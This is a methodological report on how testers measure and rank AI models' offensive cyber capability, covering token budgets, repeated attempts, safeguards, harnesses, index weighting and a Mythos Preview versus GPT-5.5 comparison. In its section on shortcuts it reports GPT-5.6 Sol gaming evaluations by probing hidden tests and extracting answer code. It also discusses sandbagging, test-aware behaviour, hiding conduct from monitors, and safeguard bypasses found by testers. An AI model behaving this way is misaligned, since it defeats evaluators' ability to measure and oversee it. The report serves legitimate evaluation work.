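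If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models' scores had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

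This test is strict, however. One point per tenfold increase is about 0.3 points per doubling. Each model had 355 runs, five at each task, so two extra successes in the second half of the budget were enough for its curve to count as still rising. Some of the ten may therefore have been close to their limit.

A curve can also level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off, the first apparently because it lacked the skill to go further and the second after completing most of the steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

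A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

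The token budget affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates that, at 80 per cent success, the leading models' horizon on its cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours long when AISI described the suite in May.

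AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for some tests so that results stay comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A low limit is reasonable for tracking progress over several years, but wrong for deciding whether a model is below a fixed bar. It can also understate a new model's lead, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. The trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

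Cost is not a strong reason to stop early. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600, which a government or a large AI company can afford.

Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs cost $4 each and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $40. If a larger budget raises the cost to $10 per run and five succeed, the cost per success falls to $20. At $25 per run, with six successes, it rises to about $42. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. For a capability bar, though, stopping at that budget could miss tasks that the model solves only at the largest one, and an attacker with a valuable target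 would pay $42 for a working exploit.

### The number of attempts

A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of tries has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9^10). Extra tries help much less when they fail for the same reason, such as the model lacking a required fact.

Models with the same average success rate can differ in how many tasks they solve when given repeated attempts. Suppose model A solves five out of ten tasks every time and never the other five, while model B solves each of the ten half the time. Both average 50 per cent. With ten tries at each task, A still solves only five, but B has about a 99 per cent chance of solving all ten. Irregular reports that Astra averaged 59 per cent on CyScenarioBench but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

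An attacker building an exploit on their own computer can try many times and keep the version that works, so success in at least one try is the better measure of exploit-building skill. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the average success rate is more relevant.

Testers need to run each task enough times to detect rare successes. If a model solves a task 10 per cent of the time, there is a 59 per cent chance that five tries will all fail. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five tries succeed, which excludes lucky guesses. Under this rule, a task with a 10 per cent success rate would be judged out of reach 92 per cent of the time. That is acceptable for studying progress between generations of models, but risky for a bar meant to identify dangerous ones.

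A total budget of 50 million tokens allows one run of that length or 20 runs of 2.5 million tokens each. None of the short runs could finish a task that needs 30 million tokens, but a single long run may use most of its tokens following an early mistake.

Testers must also decide whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. On a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models try again within a run added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. In AISI's cyber tests, the model receives feedback on whether it has completed the task. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

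### Refusals and safeguards

Developers restrict the use of a model for hacking mainly by training it to refuse some requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous material. Either safeguard can give a capable model a low score, and refusals probably explain Astra's poor result on Vals AI's leaderboard.

Official testers therefore often ask developers to turn the classifiers off. AISI does this to measure the most a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* on its July 2026 tests. METR, a research group that tests AI models, disclosed that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one (METR, 2026). Turning off classifiers doesn't remove refusals learned in training, so testers still have to separate refusals from failed attempts. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a summary of practice by the Frontier Model Forum,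 an association of AI companies, recommends checking for refusals whenever a score is low.

A test without classifiers is the right one for a capability bar, even though most customers can't use the model without them, because someone might steal the parameters, find a way around the safeguards, or be one of the few customers with full access. For an open-weight model, such a test also comes close to measuring what the public gets, since anyone running the model can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals.

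To estimate how dangerous a closed model is in the version customers use, testers have to measure its safeguards separately. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, but it could not verify OpenAI's final fix, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Counting successful attacks on safeguards can also mislead. In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues had small models write 225 attacks each on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asking for instructions on hacking and explosives and for a fraudulent email. An automated judge rated 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 61 per cent as successful, and the reader found usable harmful content in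 46 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because only one person read the answers. Three automated graders using a published standard for harmful answers also found GPT-4o much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

This distinction mattered for the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the trigger to be a method of bypassing the safeguards, essentially by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the controls after CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". If this account is right, the decision depended heavily on the safeguards, which a capability test with the classifiers off would not have measured.

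### Elicitation, shortcuts and underperformance

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They can improve the instructions, add tools or give the model extra training. Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's own result is only a lower bound on the model's capability, since an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get more from it.

Unequal effort on the harness can distort a ranking. A company that spends months adapting a harness to its own model and an afternoon adapting it to a rival's will probably find its own model ahead. Testers can also make the mistake of tuning the harness on the tasks they use for the final score, as happened with the nine planted flaws. They can avoid this by tuning the harness on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

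A model may also raise its score by cheating. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50 per cent success on software tasks rather than hacking tasks. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model used its trial submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how METR's estimate depends on the treatment of these attempts.

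| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of how to count cheating can change a model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that counting cheating as failure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the field.

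Testers should publish the score with cheating counted as failure and describe the shortcuts separately, because some shortcuts are evidence of cyber capability. Breaking into a scoring system takes hacking skill, which a failure mark alone wouldn't record. But reading an answer key doesn't show that a model can break into a hospital, where there is no answer key. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to use the same wording for every model.

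A model may instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider this when a score is low and to compare results from different kinds of test. Reading the model's reasoning can also help. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and saw the model reason about the test environment. This suggests that a model could recognise a test and act differently in it, though it does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol held back. METR also warns that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring, in which case a clean transcript would be weaker evidence that a model had behaved well.

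Realistic tests also need secure containment, because a model that can break into real systems may attack ones outside the test.

### The model or the best system

A capability bar could apply to the bare model in a standard harness, or to the best system an attacker could build around it.

A standard harness gives every model the same tools and budget, so another laboratory can repeat the test and differences in score mostly reflect the models. Developers also know in advance how their model will be tested. But the harness may suit one company's models better than another's, and attackers can use a better one. If a model can pass 20 per cent of tasks in one harness and 80 per cent in another, making the first one the standard would badly understate the danger.

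Testing the best possible system is closer to the purpose of a bar, which is to limit what attackers can do, but nobody knows what the best system is. AgentFlow's automated search for a good browser-attacking harness used 192 processors for a week and found ten zero-days with an open-weight model, but another team might have found more. A model could also be below the bar at release and above it six months later because somebody published a better harness. This approach can also credit a model with work done by ordinary software, as the experiment with planted flaws shows.

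A standard harness is better for comparing models, provided they all get the same budget. To apply a fixed bar, testers should build the strongest harness they can and leave a margin because others may get higher scores. Suppose the bar is 60 points, and a model scores 45 in the standard harness and 57 in the strongest one, with its score still rising at the largest budget. An official should use the 45 to rank the model against others, but should treat it as having reached the bar, since a larger budget might easily add three points.

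Riegler and colleagues would make whoever builds the harness responsible for assessing the whole system. EU law does not clearly cover harness builders, because its one-third threshold for modified models counts training compute, and building a harness uses none. Riegler and colleagues accept that attackers would ignore this duty, and intend it for people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and government buyers.

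For others to compare a score with their own, a test report must state:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the harness, its tools and internet access, and whether the testers tuned it on the scored tasks
- the token budget and any time limit, with scores at several smaller budgets
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
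- the hints and feedback that the model received
- the number of refusals, separate from failed attempts
- the number of shortcuts, and how the testers scored them
- the score of a much weaker model in the same harness
- the defences on the target, including whether anyone was watching it
- who could change or block the report before publication.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol covers the last point unusually well. It states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and that METR did not change its conclusions as a result. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is a good model for reporting budgets and attempts. It states that Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens on The Last Ones but only 5 of up to 100 million, so readers can see that the later part of the model's curve rests on fewer runs.

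## Combining many results into one ranking

Several tests give each model several scores, but most decisions need a single answer. A model that is better than the others at every part of an attack ranks first. When models have different strengths, someone must decide how much each strength counts before ranking them.

### How weights change the order

Suppose testers give two models scores out of 100 for finding flaws, building exploits and moving through a network. The last two columns of the table show each model's combined score, first with equal weights and then with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

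| Model | Finding flaws | Building exploits | Intrusion | Equal weights | Extra weight on finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 53 | 56 |

B ranks first when the three skills have equal weights. A ranks first if finding flaws gets more than about 43 per cent of the total weight and the other two skills split the rest equally. There is no good reason to choose 42 per cent over 44, so whoever sets the weights in effect decides whether A or B ranks first.

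An average may also be the wrong way to combine the scores. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by either of two routes, so a weak result on one shouldn't cancel out a strong result on the other, as it would in an average. Meta's corporate-network outcome requires every stage of an attack, so skill at finding flaws can't make up for getting stuck on the first machine. If the scores were success rates for three consecutive stages, multiplying them would make sense, and A would complete about 10 per cent of attacks (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3) and B about 14 per cent.

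Equal weights may not give the tests equal influence either. If every model scores between 90 and 95 on one test and between 10 and 80 on another, the second test will decide almost the whole ranking. A tester can guard against these problems by publishing the separate scores and trying a range of weights. If the same model comes first every time, the choice among those weights doesn't affect which model ranks first.

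### Semgrep's test of one kind of flaw

Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested models on insecure direct object references (IDORs). A website with this flaw fetches a record by its number without checking that the record belongs to the person asking, so a customer can change the number and read someone else's data. These flaws are hard to find automatically because they consist of a missing check, so there is no dangerous command to search for.

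Semgrep used two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. It combined them into a single figure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Semgrep warned that these results came from one task, one dataset and one run. GLM-5.2 also ran in a different harness from Claude Code, so its two-point lead over Opus 4.6 means very little.

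Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". This is a narrower claim than the title's suggestion that GLM-5.2 rivals Mythos. It is compatible with the test result because finding IDORs and building exploits are different skills. A ranking based only on IDORs would put GLM-5.2 ahead of the Claude models in the June test, while one based on exploits would put Mythos far ahead of GLM-5.2.

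In August, Semgrep added Mythos and many other models. The table shows five of the 17 results it ranked in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
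| Kimi K3 | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came first on precision and last on recall. Mythos came fifth on precision and fifteenth on recall, finding 20 of 144 real flaws. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is itself a choice, since false alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers.

Mythos's low recall ranking is weak evidence about its ability. Semgrep could run it only in Anthropic's own security harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw besides IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to judge Mythos's answers and a fixed matching rule to judge the other models' answers. GLM-5.2's score fell from 39 per cent in June to 27 per cent in August on what Semgrep describes as its standard dataset, so small differences between models are not reliable.

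A new version of a model can improve at one skill and get worse at another. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had an F1 score of only 20 per cent in the August test. Its developer, Z.ai, claims that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, according to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. If both results are right, whether GLM-5.3 counts as an advance on GLM-5.2 depends on how much weight the ranking gives each skill.

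### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and government contractor, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index in *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026). The index combines two skills with equal weights, and the paper gives results for nine American and nine Chinese models.

The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. Its two targets are a small program with a planted flaw and a large software library in real use with a subtle flaw that nobody had reported.

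The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on a company-style network, from scanning the network to gaining full administrative control. Booz Allen runs the attack with and without a stolen login, and checks the model's progress against the network's logs. The models issue commands one at a time, with no special harness. The index is the average of the two scores.

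| Model (rank) | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (1) | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 (2) | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3) | 39 | 53 | Moving between machines | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (4) | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| Kimi K3 (5) | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 (6) | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
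| Claude Opus 4.8 (7) | 22 | 50 | Obtaining passwords | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15) | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |

Mythos has the highest score on both parts, so it ranks first whatever the weights. It gained full control in every attempt with a stolen login. It was also the only model to succeed without one, which is why Booz Allen says only Mythos can carry out the whole attack.

The order lower down is much less certain. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, and Kimi K3 tie at 38 only because the weights are equal. Raising the weight of vulnerability research to 60 per cent would put Kimi K3 ahead by 38 to 34, and lowering it to 40 per cent would put Muse Spark ahead by 42 to 38. Opus 4.8 also has a higher kill-chain score than GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 took full control of the network at least once and Opus 4.8 got no further than obtaining passwords. Opus 4.8 may have reached the earlier stages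 more reliably, but someone worried about a complete takeover would probably rank GLM-5.2 higher.

Booz Allen also gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness and reports that it then "rivaled" Mythos. The model had ranked fifteenth without the harness, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen doesn't give a score for Sonnet with the harness or say how the other 17 models would do with it. The result still shows that a model with a low rank in the index isn't necessarily safe. It doesn't show that Sonnet is as capable as Mythos, because Mythos might also have improved with the harness.

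A later edition of *The Offensive Frontier* includes an addendum that reports tests of newer models and replaces parts of the original ranking. By 28 October, Booz Allen had expanded the index to 30 models and put Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. The highest kill-chain score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, while the highest for an American model was 86. Some models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to attack at all, so their places in the index don't measure how well they could attack.

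Booz Allen sells cyber services and used the press release for its index to launch a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming. It published the component scores, which lets readers try other weights, but the original table has no confidence intervals.

### Item response theory

A weighted average requires every model to be tested on the same benchmarks. But developers report results on different benchmarks, and old ones become too easy. Averages also count every point equally, although going from 50 to 55 per cent may take much less improvement than going from 94 to 99.

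Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions, deals with both problems. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, on the same scale. The basic formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

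For a task with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, raising a model's ability from 1 to 2 increases its success rate from 50 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases the rate only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. In both cases the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor, about 2.7. The benchmark score barely changes in the second case because the task is too easy for models at that level. If *a* were 3, raising ability from 1 to 2 would increase the success rate from 50 to 95 per cent, so the task would be very good for distinguishing those two models but of little use for comparing any others.

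The method can also compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap. Suppose we have an easy, a middle and a hard test, each with *a* equal to 1, and we set the middle test's difficulty at 0. Model P scores 50 per cent on the middle test, so its ability is 0, and 88 per cent on the easy test, which puts that test's difficulty at −2. Model Q scores 73 per cent on the middle test, so its ability is 1, and 27 per cent on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty at 2. We can then predict that P would score about 12 per cent on the hard test, which it never took. Real scores don't fit perfectly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that give the smallest overall error.

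All of this assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Models A and B from the start of this section don't fit that assumption, because A is better at finding flaws and B is better at everything else. The calculation would still give each model a single ability score, and which one ranked higher would depend largely on how many tests of each kind it included.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

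Epoch AI uses this method to combine benchmarks into a general index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, applied the formula to models' scores on whole benchmarks rather than on single tasks, and left out models with three or fewer results.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch recalculates everything when it adds data, so a model's value can change without new tests of that model. A rule with a threshold of 155, for example, would therefore have to specify the edition of the index. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* explains that Anthropic calculates its own version with benchmarks that are not public and gets different numbers.

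A general index might predict hacking ability, because hacking requires many of the same skills as programming. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicted models' time horizons on METR's software tasks fairly well, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the index draws on coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), and developers can improve a model's hacking without improving its other abilities.

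Ho and colleagues found this kind of specialisation even among general skills. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. A general index could easily underrate a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has a large lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. The index is useful for choosing which models to test, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether one of them is above a cyber bar.

 

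Epoch has built a separate Cyber-ECI for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building and one of which measures defence (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The choice of benchmarks still affects how much each kind of task counts. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks enter as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty, while ExploitBench enters as one. The index summarises exploit-building reasonably well, but it would probably miss a large improvement in finding flaws.

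Epoch also corrects for impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch treats 65 per cent as the maximum score. Mythos Preview's 157 counted successes are 17.5 per cent of all 898 tasks, but about 27 per cent of those Epoch thinks are possible. Without the correction, the formula would treat some impossible tasks as very hard ones.

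### Time horizons for cyber tasks

An index value such as 150 has no meaning outside its own scale, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats time horizons as an application of item response theory that gives a result people can interpret but makes it harder to combine many benchmarks.

Testers find a horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. In a simple version, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*). If *h* is 4, the model completes one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and 12-hour tasks 25 per cent of the time. Its horizon is therefore 4 hours at 50 per cent success but 1 hour at 80 per cent, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

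AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model can complete with 80 per cent success. It uses a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

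In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

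The February estimate does not depend heavily on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A curve can't show where a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent if the model hardly ever fails. Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could solve only 61 per cent of all tasks of this length, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that it could solve all six in a random sample.

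Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made separate estimates with ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus and AISI used different tasks and budgets, but both found rapid growth and a recent acceleration, which makes those findings more credible. The exact rate remains uncertain.

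A time horizon would be a fairly intuitive way to state a capability bar, for example "80 per cent success on tasks that take an expert a full day". But AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A model that meets the bar could therefore still fail at a particular day-long task that an attacker needs done.

### Gaps in months

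Officials often want to know how many months it will take an open-weight model to match a restricted one. AISI calculates this gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the gap was 4 months. On the longer network attacks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of just under 7 months.

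DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, 5 months after Opus 4.5 was released. AISI summarises the gap for the two open-weight models as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range is slightly too low for V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier and was not the leading model even then, so V4-Pro's gap on that test must be more than 7 months.

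A gap in months is a poor measure of how much less capable the open-weight model is. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 8 months, a model 5 months behind has a horizon about 65 per cent as long as theirs. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is about 48 per cent. The open-weight model could therefore fall further behind in ability while the gap in months stayed the same.

The method also relies on past releases. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Until one does, the gap to those models can only be stated as a minimum, which grows every month. The calculation also uses release dates, so a developer that holds back a finished model for three months makes the gap look three months shorter.

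AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, which had replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model. In their preliminary results, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

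The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale inspired by item response theory, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91 per cent of the time after gaining 400 points, and about 64 per cent after gaining 100. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider confidence interval than the other models' estimates because it uses only ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The other estimates use more tasks and cover more skills. Even with a narrow interval, an estimate from ExploitBench alone would not measure how good Kimi K3 is at skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

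Tests by other organisations help fill that gap. The table compares GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the five results in this section that cover both.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 |
| Semgrep's IDOR test in August, F1 | 27% | 34% to 37% |
| Booz Allen, vulnerability research | 27 | 38 |
| Booz Allen, kill chain | 47 | 38 |

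Kimi K3 leads on four of the five, which is better evidence that it is the stronger model overall than any single score. The exception matters because the two models rank in opposite orders on The Last Ones and Booz Allen's kill-chain test, though both measure intrusion. Booz Allen describes its network as defended, while The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the testers gave the models different tools. Either difference, or chance, could explain the reversal. An official who cares mainly about attacks on defended networks would need to run both models again in the same harness before ranking them.

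## A worked comparison: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company, which only Mythos Preview had done before. Officials needed to know whether GPT-5.5 had already caught up, because if it had, operators of critical infrastructure had much less time to strengthen their defences than Anthropic's estimate implied.

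Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, have overtaken both. The comparison is still useful because few pairs of closed models have such a full public record.

Nearly every result is affected by which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which is a copy saved during development, from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and some of the published scores are for that version. Two people could therefore disagree about whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview because they were looking at scores for different versions.

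### Size and compute

The cyber chapters of the two companies' system cards (the reports developers publish on a new model's tests) give no parameter count or training compute figure, so outsiders have had to guess.

One such guess appears in the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter put Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP each. He started from 200,000 H100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations per second, and assumed that they ran at 40 per cent of that speed for three months:

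4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

This calculation estimates how much compute a company with that many chips could use for one model. It would give the same answer for any two companies with similar data centres, so it can't show which model took more compute. The discussion also doesn't identify Spud as GPT-5.5. Vladimir Nesov gives the same figure in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, where he assigns it to "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". The two estimates appear to come from the same person, so the second adds little support to the first.

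The guesses about size vary more. The commenter suggested about 10 trillion parameters for Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for Spud, based on the memory of the servers each company was likely to use. Another commenter argued that GPT-5 series models have about 2 trillion, partly because Nvidia's chief executive had discussed a GPT model of that size in a presentation. Mythos might therefore be 1.4 to 5 times as large as GPT-5.5.

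If the compute estimate is even roughly right, both models are far above the legal thresholds, at about 130 times the EU's and 13 times California's. That would be enough to select both for testing, but not to rank one above the other. Published databases may not help, because some of their compute figures come from benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes its figure for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, as "imputed from benchmark scores". Using such a figure to predict benchmark scores would be circular.

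Exact parameter and compute figures from the developers might not have settled the comparison either. The two versions of Mythos Preview presumably have the same number of parameters and nearly the same pre-training compute, yet one was level with GPT-5.5 and the other was well ahead of it.

### Scores on the same tests

The table lists four benchmarks with scores for both models under reasonably similar conditions. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each flaw, one for each capability the model demonstrates.

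| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks | 73% (early version) | 66.7% | AISI ran both; OpenAI published the second |
| CyberGym | 83% | 81.8% | Developers' own |
| CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 26% | Irregular's test; each developer published its own model's score |
| ExploitBench, without hints | 9.55 of 16 | 4.30 of 16 | Benchmark's leaderboard |
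| ExploitBench, with occasional hints | 9.90 of 16 | 5.51 of 16 | Benchmark's leaderboard |

Mythos Preview leads on all of them, but the first three leads are too small to mean much. On CyberGym the gap is about 18 tasks out of 1,507. Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point from chance alone, and each developer used its own harness. Both scores are close to the practical ceiling, which Epoch AI puts at about 95 per cent.

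CyScenarioBench has very few challenges. GPT-5.5 attempted 11, so each challenge is worth about 9 percentage points, and the gap between the models is only 3 points. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the figures from different developers are comparable, but the small sample still leaves doubt about the gap.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 per cent on AISI's expert tasks, plus or minus 15.9 points. The early Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent, which is well inside that range. The margin is wide because there are few tasks, and the published figures are consistent with a set of 21. When AISI counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5 per cent, the highest of any model AISI had tested. An official could have ranked either model first on these tasks by choosing how to count repeated attempts.

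On ExploitBench, by contrast, the gap between the models is far too large to put down to luck. With hints, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 browser flaws and GPT-5.5 did so on 2, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. The assumption most favorable to GPT-5.5 is that its two successes were on flaws where Mythos Preview failed. In that case, exactly one model succeeded on each of 23 flaws, and on 21 of them it was Mythos Preview. If each model were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 15,000 times. Lee and Brumley's paper counts 18 successes for Mythos Preview instead of 21, but that doesn't change the conclusion. A more serious reservation is that outsiders can't check Mythos Preview's full runs in the same way as the other models' runs, because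 they are not in the same public archive.

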